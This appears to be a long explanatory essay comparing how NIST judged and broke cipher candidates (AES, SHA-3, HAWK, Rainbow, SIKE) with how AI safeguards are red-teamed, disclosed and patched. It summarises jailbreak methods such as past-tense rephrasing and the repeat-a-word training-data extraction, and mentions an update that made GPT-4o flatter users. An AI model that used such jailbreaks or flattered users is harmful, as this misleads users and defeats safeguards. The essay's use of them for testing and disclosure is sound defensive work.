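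One attack covers all ten rounds of AES, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key, so cryptographers generally treat it as a slightly faster key search. If they counted it, AES would have no security margin.

The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be the more significant finding. This failure is some evidence of AES's strength, but how much depends on how thoroughly the model searched. In its first runs, it concluded that such a well-studied cipher had no easy attacks left to find, and stopped. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas and repeatedly refused to let it switch to an easier target. An organizer who had stopped after those first runs would have recorded a failed attack on seven rounds of AES.

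### How NIST chose Rijndael

When the comment period ended in May 2000, NIST's selection team considered scoring each finalist numerically. It decided against this because many criteria were subjective and people disagreed about how to weight them. The team also worried that a scoring system would seem unfair if the public had not discussed it first.

NIST put security first, but used it as a minimum standard. It concluded that all five AES finalists were secure enough, then compared their speed, memory use and flexibility. Rijndael could therefore win despite having a smaller security margin than three of its rivals.

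Rijndael had a large advantage on small devices. In one smart-card study, it prepared a key and encrypted a block in about 35,000 processor cycles, while Serpent took 219,000. Its program took 980 bytes, a quarter of what Serpent needed. When programmers in another study protected all five finalists against attackers who measure a card's power consumption, Rijndael ran nearly three times as fast as the runner-up. It also had the fastest key setup and did well in hardware. Serpent was generally the slowest finalist in software because its designers had used twice as many cipher rounds as they thought necessary.

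Some commenters wanted NIST to add cipher rounds to Rijndael. One suggested rule was to use twice as many as the best attack could break, which would have meant 14 instead of 10 for a 128-bit key and made encryption about 40% slower. NIST declined. Commenters did not agree on how many cipher rounds to add or to which finalists, and the change would have made much of the performance data useless. For some finalists, it was unclear how to generate the extra key material. Rijndael's designers, who could have proposed the change themselves after the first evaluation round, said 10 was enough.

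So far they have been right. NIST could not have known this in 2000, and the record since then doesn't show that a ratio of 1.4 is safe for other ciphers.

NIST also had to decide whether to choose more than one algorithm. A second one would have been useful if someone broke the first or claimed a patent on it. But companies expected customers to demand both, which would raise costs and expose them to more patent claims. At the last AES conference, the vast majority of attendees favored a single winner. NIST chose one algorithm and named no backup, partly because an official backup would soon have become a requirement in practice. If AES failed, people could temporarily use Triple DES, an older and slower standard that applies DES three times, and NIST could reconsider the other finalists.

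### Why Keccak became SHA-3

NIST was more openly cautious in the SHA-3 competition. When it cut the candidates from 14 to five in December 2010, it said it had passed over some exceptionally fast functions because something about them made its staff "nervous", although it knew of no clear attack on the full versions. The large amount of chip space required counted against a couple of other candidates.

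NIST also viewed some candidates less favorably because their designers had changed them a great deal or because few people had published analysis of them. It treated the lack of analysis as a sign that a candidate might not be ready, whereas a simple ratio of cipher rounds would have rewarded that candidate for having no known attacks.

Chang and colleagues concluded in the final report that all five finalists were good enough, so NIST again chose on other grounds. It picked Keccak, which had a large security margin. Researchers had produced actual collisions for versions with four of its 24 rounds, but were nowhere near doing so for the full function. BLAKE and Skein were faster in software on many ordinary computers, but Keccak was very efficient in hardware, and its adjustable capacity made it flexible.

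Keccak's other advantage was that it worked very differently from SHA-2, the existing family of standard hash functions. NIST had started the competition because it feared that the attacks on SHA-1 would be extended to SHA-2. By 2012 this had not happened, and NIST expected people to go on using SHA-2 for years. It therefore wanted a second function that an attack on SHA-2 was unlikely to break as well. BLAKE and Skein relied on the same mixture of addition, rotation and bitwise operations as SHA-2, so a new attack on such designs was more likely to break them too.

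### Several kinds of mathematics for the post-quantum standards

For the post-quantum standards, NIST deliberately chose algorithms with different mathematical foundations. Unlike a block cipher such as AES, which is a messy combination of small operations, a public-key algorithm depends on one mathematical problem being hard. A single discovery about that problem could break every algorithm built on it.

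| Algorithm | Use | Mathematical basis | Data sent, smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (Kyber) | Key establishment | Structured lattices | 768-byte ciphertext |
| HQC | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | Ciphertext of about 4,400 bytes |
| ML-DSA (Dilithium) | Signatures | Structured lattices | 2,420-byte signature |
| Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices | Signature of about 666 bytes |
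| SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+) | Signatures | Hash functions | 7,856-byte signature |

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and attackers have to solve problems such as finding a point unusually close to another. A structured lattice has a repeating pattern, which allows small keys and fast programs but might also help an attacker. NIST chose Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon largely for their performance. It also selected SPHINCS+, which has large signatures but relies only on the security of a hash function, so that signatures would not depend on lattices alone.

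NIST applied the same reasoning to key establishment. Three of its four finalists used structured lattices, and NIST planned to take at most one of them, since a second would have added little protection. It then kept four algorithms of other kinds for further study. Attackers soon broke one, SIKE, and the remaining three used error-correcting codes.

According to the fourth-round report by Alagic and colleagues, NIST chose HQC over BIKE, although BIKE sends less data, because NIST was more confident in the estimate of how often HQC's decryption fails. An attacker can sometimes learn about the key from such failures. Another candidate, Classic McEliece, has a long record of resisting attack, but its public keys are at least 261,120 bytes long. NIST recommends ML-KEM for general use and regards HQC as a backup.

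Developers who combine several AI safeguards need the same kind of variety. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same attack, so a tester who defeats one should always try that attack on the other.

### What could serve as a margin for AI safeguards

NIST could choose the best of several adequate ciphers, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually has no rival candidates, so it needs a minimum standard. It also needs to know how close attackers came to defeating the safeguards or, if they succeeded, how few resources they needed.

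The success rate per attempt is the easiest measure to collect. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the contest's rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.966^100, or about 97%.

A low success rate per attempt can therefore mean that a persistent attacker is nearly certain to succeed. The most robust model in that contest had a rate of 1.47%, which gives an attacker a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would need a rate of about 0.01%. In cryptographers' terms, an attacker facing a 3.4% rate expects to need about 29 attempts, or roughly 2^5.

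But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one attacker in ten has found a method that works 34% of the time, and the other nine have no method that works. The average rate is still 3.4%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 100 attempts is now only about 10%. Organizers should report results for each attacker as well as the overall rate.

Expert hours to the first jailbreak are closer to a security level, because they measure how much work an attack takes. Suppose ten teams have 200 hours each, and six find a universal jailbreak, after 15, 40, 60, 90, 130 and 170 hours. The average for those six is 84 hours, but it leaves out the four teams that failed. The median for all ten is about 150 hours.

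The fastest team's time, 15 hours, is the most important figure for security. Cryptographers judge a cipher by its best known attack, and once one person publishes a jailbreak, others can use it in minutes. Organizers should also record which AI tools the teams used, since a better tool could cut 150 hours to two.

Attacking deliberately weakened safeguards is the closest equivalent to attacking a cipher with fewer rounds, and it can produce useful information even when nobody defeats the full system. A developer might protect a model with refusal training, a filter on requests, a filter on answers and a monitor that closes suspicious accounts. Testers could attack versions with one layer missing, then two. If they succeed whenever the answer filter is missing and never when it is present, most of the protection depends on that filter.

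These layers are less alike than cipher rounds, so a ratio such as "three of four layers" would mean little. A filter's threshold gives a more regular scale. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1 and normally blocks anything above 0.5. The organizers could test weaker versions with thresholds of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If attackers get through at 0.7 but not at 0.6, the normal setting has a small safety margin. A stricter setting blocks more legitimate requests, much as extra rounds make a cipher slower.

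NIST's objections apply here too. A popular model will look weaker because more people have attacked it, and an unfamiliar kind of filter will look stronger until attackers learn how it works. The measure is most useful for comparing a developer's new safeguards with its old ones, using equally skilled teams and the same number of hours. Since a weakened system may give dangerous answers more readily, organizers should restrict who can use it or test it with harmless questions that the filters have been trained to block.

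### Recognizing a correct answer

All of these measures depend on being able to tell when an attack has succeeded. For a cipher, this is easy once the attacker produces a key. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message whose encrypted form they already have, then check that the result matches. A wrong key has one chance in 2^128 of matching on a single 128-bit block. The check takes a fraction of a second and requires neither expertise nor trust in the attacker.

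Nobody can run the seven-round AES attack, so Nasr and Carlini checked its parts separately. They wrote a computer-checked proof that the method would reject wrong keys with high probability, and they timed its two basic steps. They also ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. Trying every key would have been quicker on such a small cipher, but the run confirmed that the parts worked together.

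No program can verify a harmful answer from an AI model. Almost anyone can tell a refusal from an answer, but it takes a specialist to tell a correct laboratory procedure for making a weapon from a fluent one with a mistake that would make it fail. The specialist may be wrong, and can't responsibly check by making the weapon. A jailbreak can also make a model comply without making its answers accurate, so counting non-refusals overstates the danger.

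Organizers can borrow the idea of the miniature cipher. They could use the same jailbreak to ask for a harmless procedure that the filters are trained to block, then have someone carry it out in a laboratory. If the procedure works, the jailbreak has not ruined the model's ability to give technical instructions. This is only indirect evidence that the model's instructions for the dangerous procedure would work, because that procedure may include steps the model doesn't know.

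They can also measure the graders' mistakes by mixing in answers that other specialists have already established as correct or incorrect. Suppose graders accept 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones in this test, then accept 18 of 100 answers from a contest. If *c* is the true share of correct answers in the contest, 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.18, so *c* is 0.10. About ten of the contest answers were therefore correct, and the graders accepted about nine of those and about nine incorrect ones.

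This calculation corrects the total but doesn't show which nine answers are wrong. That matters when a few answers determine whether an attacker has refuted the developer's claim. Organizers should have a second pair of specialists grade those answers without seeing the first pair's scores, and decide before the contest what happens if the two pairs disagree.

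## Responding when a candidate is broken

When an attack on a NIST candidate proves valid, the designers have to repair the algorithm or abandon it. The ten designers of the signature scheme HAWK abandoned it on July 29, 2026, the day after Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK was then the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates in NIST's third evaluation round for additional signatures. It was fast, had signatures of just 555 bytes, and used whole-number arithmetic throughout, which is easier to program safely than the floating-point arithmetic in Falcon.

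### A grid in disguise

HAWK uses the simplest kind of lattice, a square grid like the one on graph paper, but with 1,024 dimensions in its smaller standard version. The public key describes the grid without showing where its axes are. The private key contains that information, and anyone who works it out can forge signatures.

A two-dimensional version shows the idea. Draw two arrows on graph paper, one going 2 squares across and 1 up, the other 5 across and 3 up. Combinations of these arrows reach every point on the grid. Now publish only their lengths and the angle between them. From these, an attacker can calculate that *x* copies of the first arrow plus *y* copies of the second have a squared length of

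5*x*² + 26*xy* + 34*y*²

One step along an axis has length 1, so the attacker looks for whole numbers that make this expression equal 1. The pair (3, −1) gives one axis and (−5, 2) gives the other. This is quick in two dimensions, but the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A symmetry is a movement that leaves the grid looking the same, such as flipping the paper over its vertical axis. Points on that axis stay where they are. The flip here turns (*x*, *y*) into (−11*x* − 30*y*, 4*x* + 11*y*). An attacker who knew that rule could solve for the points that don't move, finding (−5, 2) and its multiples without any search. In HAWK, an attacker could use a symmetry of the right kind to find a grid with at most half as many dimensions. Halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent, so an attack that would have taken 2^150 operations takes about 2^75.

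The full grid has a vast number of symmetries, but most are hard to work out from the public key. HAWK's designers knew of some easy ones from the start. In 2024 Hengyi Luo and colleagues found another, which turns known short vectors into new ones. This broke an assumption in HAWK's security argument that an attacker who had seen many short vectors could not produce a new one. The designers repaired the argument by changing the definition of "new", without making HAWK larger or slower.

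Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, then showed that any further symmetry would help an attacker recover the private key and would halve the number of security bits. They thought it plausible that no other symmetries were easy to find, since otherwise HAWK would be much weaker than people believed. This reasoning relies on HAWK being secure, and they acknowledged that the underlying problem might be easier than assumed. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, so the team knew what kind of discovery would weaken it.

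NIST was also uneasy about HAWK. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on NIST's mailing list, quotes the agency's view that HAWK's main challenge would be "a more complete understanding" of its relatively novel security assumptions.

### What Claude found

An Anthropic researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices set several Claude agents to work on HAWK. According to Anthropic, finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One agent rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

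Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack, which has three steps:

1. The attacker uses the public key to write down a set of linear equations. Their whole-number solutions form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as HAWK's, and one of its shortest vectors is a hidden symmetry.
2. The attacker searches for the shortest vectors, which is the expensive part. For HAWK-512, the smaller standard version, this means solving search problems in 257 dimensions. The designers had expected attackers to need 452.
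3. A test of odd and even numbers picks out the right vector, and van Gent and Pulles's method turns it into a working private key.

The first step derives its equations by comparing the private key with a copy in which one basic number has changed sign. Earlier attacks on this problem relied on complex conjugation instead. The rest of the attack mostly combines known tools. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that he finds this especially concerning because AI is good at applying known tools thoroughly.

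Van Gent and Pulles may still be right that no more *easy* symmetries exist. Finding this symmetry takes exponential work, but less than finding the private key directly.

| Version | Purpose | Estimated cost of finding a key, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Security category 1 | 2^150 | At most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | Security category 5 | 2^288 | At most 2^182 |

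The HAWK-256 figures come from Anthropic's announcement and measure something different from the figures in the other two rows. For a single search on HAWK-256, the paper gives 2^62 and 2^38, or 2^74 and 2^52 when counted in gates. For the larger versions, it also gives less cautious estimates of about 2^81 and 2^147, whose exponents are close to half the original ones.

By any of these estimates, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 fall short of their security categories, which require attacks to use at least about 2^143 and 2^272 gates. The attack therefore counts as a break, although 2^108 operations are still far more than anyone can perform.

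A second AI-assisted attack appeared in the same weeks. Luo told NIST's mailing list that GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the draft is dated July 17, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. The attack uses a different method and is weaker than Anthropic's, leaving a search in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512 instead of 257. Still, the second attack makes it less likely that HAWK would have lasted long without Anthropic's project.

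### Checking the attack

On June 25, a month before the real attack became public, four other researchers posted one that looked more serious. If four unproven assumptions held, their method would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, so larger keys would give little protection. The researchers said they were not claiming a break until they had tested those assumptions.

Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, tested the method on tiny versions of HAWK. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) recalls that the work took about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on the smallest version and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. If the claim had been right, doubling the size should have raised the number of attempts needed about eightfold, but the quantity that determines this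 number rose about 360-fold. One of the four assumptions was wrong, and by June 30 the researchers had conceded that it did not support their conclusion.

Anthropic's attack was much easier to confirm because it ran to completion on HAWK-256. The program takes a public key, produces a private key that works as well as the original, signs a message with it and has HAWK's official software check the signature. The expected running time is three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News. HAWK's designers had published this small version to give attackers something they could break, and running the attack on it avoided a long argument over estimates.

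An organizer can require a demonstration of this kind from anyone who reports an attack. Saarinen proposed on the mailing list that AI-assisted attacks should come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target. The cryptographer Daniel Apon asked for agreed rules for judging such claims, because reviewers will otherwise receive more than they can handle. The same requirement would suit jailbreak reports, where the reporter would supply a script that the organizers can run on a named version of the model.

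### Telling the designers, then everyone

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. Before publication, the designers reviewed the work and pointed out which parts of the attack had come from other people's research. Straznickas and Weis thank them for this and note that AI assistance makes it harder to give proper credit. Anthropic also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners.

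This is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw first tells those responsible for the system and agrees with them on a date for telling the public. It exists mainly to protect users while someone prepares a fix. HAWK had no users to protect, so the main benefit was giving its designers time to look for errors in the claim before it became public.

The delay also left other cryptographers studying HAWK without knowing about the real attack, which the scheme's designers had already heard about by the time Saarinen published his refutation on July 5. A few weeks' delay is tolerable, but a much longer one would waste the time of the few people a public competition relies on, so an organizer should set a limit on the delay before the first report arrives.

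On July 28 Weis posted the result to NIST's mailing list, and Anthropic released the paper and the code. According to a timeline that Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reconstructed from the thread, Apon replied within about five hours that the result had checked out independently, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the first post. As of July 29, The Hacker News had found nobody outside Anthropic who had rerun the key recovery. The designers' confirmation was stronger evidence than a rerun, because they understood the scheme best and had the most to gain from finding a mistake in the result.

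The 17 hours are a poor guide to how long a response takes. The designers had known for at least four weeks and had probably mostly decided what to do. NIST did not have to rule on the attack; it only marked HAWK as withdrawn on its *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page. If the designers had refused to withdraw, NIST could have dropped the scheme at the end of the evaluation round.

### Why nobody repaired HAWK

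The attack is exponential, so larger keys would have restored the lost security. In fact a repaired version already existed. At an attack cost of 2^182, or even 2^147, HAWK-1024 still meets the requirement for category 1, the job HAWK-512 was meant to do. But it is more than twice as large:

| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 |
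| HAWK-1024 | 2,440 | 1,221 | 3,661 |
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |

HAWK was about the same total size as Falcon before the attack and avoided Falcon's awkward arithmetic. After the attack, it would have been about as large as ML-DSA, which is already a standard and uses better-studied mathematics. NIST had said that a new lattice scheme would have to beat both Falcon and ML-DSA by a wide margin.

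HAWK's designers considered doubling the parameters or using a more elaborate lattice structure, but concluded that either would make the scheme uncompetitive. Straznickas and Weis identify some number systems that avoid the attack, so changing the number system might have helped more. But they estimate that a related attack would still cut the size of the search to about 72% of what the designers had assumed. The designers would also have had to start again with a scheme that nobody had analyzed.

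Deciding how to respond to a break is easier in a competition because the organizers ask whether the repaired candidate would still be worth choosing. An AI developer seldom asks this about its own model. If a stricter filter would stop a jailbreak but also block a tenth of legitimate biology questions, the repaired model may no longer be useful to biologists, and the developer should compare it with the older model it was meant to replace.

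### Reporting a flaw in an AI model

Anyone who breaks a NIST candidate can post the attack where every interested cryptographer will see it, but someone who finds a jailbreak has to work out whether the developer wants to hear about it. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty program in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and directed people to report them through a separate form. In July 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological risks, but entrants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

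Some researchers have followed the disclosure rules of software security. In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT would start to reproduce its training data when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. They told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days, a common period for software flaws, before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. For about $200, they had extracted more than 10,000 passages, some containing people's contact details.

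Such reports reach only the developer that the finder thinks to contact, although a jailbreak found on one company's model often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared system. Finders would fill in a standard form with the model version, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. Developers would run disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers and accept reports of more than security bugs. A coordination center would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, including those that build products on someone else's model.

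The center is the most useful of these ideas and the hardest to set up. Straznickas and Weis could explain in an appendix why their attack doesn't affect Falcon, because Falcon's design is public. A person with a jailbreak can learn whether it works on other models only by trying it, which may break each company's terms of service. A center with permission from the developers could run the same test in an afternoon. But it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need strong security and a rule for when to publish.

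Developers have built a narrower version for themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This may get a warning to a competitor quickly, but it does little for outside researchers or for small companies that are not members, and the public can't see what the members report or how they respond.

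### Patching one input

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak usually tries to reproduce it first, then judges how much harm it could do. The developer can block the exact wording within hours and suspend accounts using it. Training a filter to recognize similar requests takes longer, and retraining the model takes longer still.

The exact wording of an attack is the least useful thing to block. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output memorized training data. OpenAI could stop that attack by refusing such requests, but the model would still have memorized the data, and another prompt might extract it. The researchers distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it.

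Retraining can have the same limitation. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rephrased harmful requests as questions about how people used to do these things. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the original requests to 88% with up to 20 rephrasings of each. Adding past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training largely stopped the trick. But a developer has to know about a trick to train against it, and too many past-tense examples made the model refuse harmless questions.

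A better patch covers a whole family of attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested this approach by taking one example of each jailbreak method, having a language model write many variations, and training a filter on the results. Attack success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for the kinds of attack the filter was trained on, and by a factor of 15 for altered versions of them. That gap is a reason to test a patch on more than the reported attack. The experiment provides little evidence about methods unrelated to any the developer has seen.

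HAWK's designers knew why the attack worked, so they could calculate how large the keys would have to be and which number systems would avoid it. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a jailbreak, because developers can rarely explain why one wording succeeds and another fails. They can only patch the model and invite people to attack it again. An organizer should therefore give the person who found the jailbreak a fixed number of hours to attack the patched model, and have someone else try as well, before recording the flaw as repaired.

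### Recalling a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and three days later it began restoring the earlier version. A sudden change can still disrupt customers who have built software around a particular version. Developers often keep old versions available for that reason, so a patch to the newest model may leave a weakness in an older one that people can still use.

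Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take them down, which made the files harder to find but did not remove the copies people already had. A developer that publishes weights deliberately can release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to remove the old one, but each user decides whether to switch.

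HAWK's specification and code are also still in circulation, but this harms almost nobody. People who sign documents with a broken scheme mainly endanger themselves and those who rely on their signatures, so they have a reason to stop once they hear about the attack. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the flawed version of a model because its safeguards fail, so testers have to find such flaws in open-weight models before release.

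### When people already depend on it

HAWK was arguably easy to withdraw only because nobody used it. The designers lost years of work, but no company had to replace anything. Deployed cryptography is much harder to change. Researchers announced a serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST has given users until the end of 2030 to stop using it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* estimates that most organizations would need years to change a cryptographic setting throughout their systems, and that some equipment can never be changed. Anthropic calls for discussion of what researchers should do when a model breaks something already in use.

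The objection is a reason to keep a period in which withdrawal is still easy. NIST does this by letting people attack candidates for years before anyone relies on them. An AI developer has customers waiting and competitors about to release their own models, so it may give outsiders only days or weeks to test its model. If they find a serious flaw the night before the launch, the developer must decide whether to delay a release it has already announced.

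Developers could make it easier to withdraw a model without waiting years. Before testing begins, they could write down which results would stop a release and have someone outside the product team decide whether a result qualifies. They could also release the new model to a small group of customers first and keep the previous one running until attackers have had time to probe the new one. If the new model fails, customers can keep using the old one, much as NIST still had ML-DSA and eight other candidates when it lost HAWK.

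## Judging what survival proves and how long it holds

HAWK had survived two evaluation rounds and three years of public attack when Claude found a flaw in it. NIST treats such survival as evidence of strength, and so does an AI developer who reports that testers spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak. One way to judge this evidence is to count how many systems that survive testing fail later.

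### How often survivors fail

Bernstein did this for the 69 post-quantum submissions that NIST accepted in 2017. He called a submission broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than finding a 128-bit AES key. He judged only the original designs, so a broken submission still counted as broken if it was later repaired. He counted unclear cases as unbroken.

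Kyber shows that it can be unclear whether a scheme has survived. Its designers estimated that attacking the smallest version, as revised in 2021, would take 2^151 gates, compared with NIST's minimum of 2^143. But they said the estimate could be off by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, and the low end of that range, 2^135, is below the minimum. Bernstein counts Kyber as unbroken, and NIST made it the main standard for key establishment.

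| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Known failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first evaluation round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Advanced by NIST to the second evaluation round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

(NIST advanced 26 candidates. Bernstein leaves out two that he considers new designs, and the other 24 correspond to 28 original submissions because some teams had merged.)

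The first evaluation round removed many weak designs. Attackers broke 30% of the submissions in about 13 months. Over the next four years and nine months, they broke a quarter of the rest, or about 6% a year. A submission that survived the first round was therefore about a fifth as likely to be broken in a given year as a new one.

But a 6% annual failure rate is high for something people expect to use for decades. If it stayed constant, about 70% of the survivors would fail within 20 years. The rate should drop as attackers eliminate the weaker designs, though a new method of attack could raise it again. Bernstein also tested the modest expectation that a submission that survives a round of public attack is at least 90% likely to be secure. If that were true and failures were independent, the chance of 12 or more of the 48 failing would be only about 1 in 450.

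Survival is evidence of resistance only to the kinds of attack that people have tried. Designers meant these algorithms to resist quantum computers, yet every break Bernstein found used an ordinary computer. He suggests that NIST's rules may partly explain this. Under those rules, an attack breaks a scheme if it takes fewer than about 2^128 operations on an ordinary computer or about 2^64 on a quantum one. For almost all the submissions, the best known attacks have been closer to the ordinary-computer threshold, so cryptanalysts have had less reason to work on quantum attacks.

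### Whether NIST chose worse than chance

The surprising figure in the table is 36%, which is higher than if NIST had simply advanced all 48 unbroken submissions.

Bernstein calculates that blind choice would produce such a result less than one time in 100. He counts only outcomes with at least ten failures among the 28 and no more than 12 among all 48. Fisher's exact test, a more usual method, takes the 12 failures as given and calculates how often 28 submissions picked at random would include at least ten of them. That would happen about one time in 24, which is much weaker evidence against NIST.

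Both calculations also treat the failures as independent, although one advance in cryptanalysis broke four of the ten designs at once. Two others, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, had merged, and a single paper broke the merged design. If each of these groups counts as one design, 6 of the 24 designs that NIST advanced failed, compared with 2 of the 20 that it dropped. Choosing at random would give a result at least that bad about 19% of the time, so the sample is too small to show that NIST chose badly.

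Some of the remaining difference may come from cryptanalysts paying more attention to the candidates NIST kept. Bernstein points out that if six more of the 20 dropped submissions were broken, and none of the others, the failure rate for all 48 would rise to 37.5%, slightly above the rate for NIST's choices. Attention probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because some dropped submissions closely resemble ones that NIST kept. Gravity-SPHINCS, for example, is very similar to SPHINCS+, so attacking one partly tests the other.

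So far, there is no good evidence that NIST's judgment made the surviving algorithms either safer or less safe. Its later choices can't settle the question yet, because the later lists are short and any list that excludes broken algorithms has a perfect record on the day it appears. An expert panel that approves an AI model after testing should expect the same doubt until someone has compared its past approvals with what happened next.

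### What people missed in Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. It was one of NIST's three signature finalists when Ward Beullens broke it in 2022. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens describes an attack that recovers a private key in an average of 53 hours.

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations. The version Beullens attacked on a laptop has 64 equations in 96 unknowns, each with 16 possible values. The private key includes a hidden set of inputs for which every equation gives zero. An attacker who finds one of these inputs can strip away a layer of the scheme, and what is left is too small to be secure.

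Beullens found a way to turn much of this quadratic problem into a linear one, which is far easier. The trick works on ordinary numbers too. If *f*(*x*) = *x*², then *f*(*x* + *y*) − *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) = 2*xy*, which is linear in *y* once *x* is known. The attack applies this to all 64 equations:

1. The attacker picks a random input *x* and calculates the 64 linear expressions.
2. For about one *x* in 15, at least one hidden input makes all 64 expressions equal zero. The attacker assumes that this *x* is one of them and uses the linear equations to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns.
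3. The attacker tries to solve the remaining quadratic equations, which takes about three and a half hours. If they have no solution, the attacker picks another *x*.

Beullens calls the idea behind this a "simple observation", but nobody had published it in 17 years.

The laptop attack targeted the version from the second evaluation round. Rainbow's designers had enlarged it slightly for the third, and Beullens estimates that the new smallest version would take 2^8 times as much work to break, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. The larger versions would still be impractical to break.

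| Rainbow in the third evaluation round | NIST's benchmark | Best attack before 2022 | Beullens's 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 2^143 gates | 2^127 | 2^69 |
| Category 3 | 2^207 gates | 2^177 | 2^157 |
| Category 5 | 2^272 gates | 2^226 | 2^206 |

Even the older attacks, which Beullens had published in 2020, needed fewer gates than NIST's benchmarks. The Rainbow Team's *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020) accepted that the attacks were basically correct, but argued that all three versions still met NIST's requirements once the work of reading memory was included.

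In 2021, these falling estimates were a better guide to Rainbow's security than its age was. Beullens writes that research on attacking Rainbow seemed to settle down after 2008 and picked up again only when the scheme entered NIST's process, so few people were looking for attacks during many of the 17 years.

A design's long record of resisting attack is only weak evidence that a modified version is secure. Rainbow had gained some of its credibility from an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which has resisted attack since 1999 at suitable parameter sizes. But Rainbow adds a second layer to UOV, and Beullens's attack exploits that layer. Alagic and colleagues list UOV itself among the nine signature schemes that NIST advanced in May 2026.

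### What people missed in SIKE

On July 5, 2022, NIST left Rainbow out of its selections but kept SIKE, a key-establishment scheme, for further study (*Third Round Status Report*). On July 30, Doge Protocol (2022) posted *Key recovery attack on SIDH* to NIST's mailing list, about a new paper by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru. Their program had broken SIKE's smallest version in 62 minutes on a single processor core, and its largest in 20 hours and 37 minutes. The program in the paper's final version, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, breaks the smallest in about ten minutes.

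SIKE builds on SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains it as a pair of secret walks through a huge network of elliptic curves. Two people start at the same curve, and each publishes the curve where their walk ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same curve, which becomes their shared secret. For this to work, they also have to publish where their walks send certain agreed points.

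Castryck and Decru recovered the secret from these extra points using Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces made from two elliptic curves. The attacker guesses the next part of one person's walk, combines two curves into a surface, and uses the published points to transform it step by step. If the guess is right, the final surface splits into two curves. A wrong guess almost never gives this result, because only about 10 in every *p* of these surfaces split, and *p* is a 434-bit number in SIKE's smallest version.

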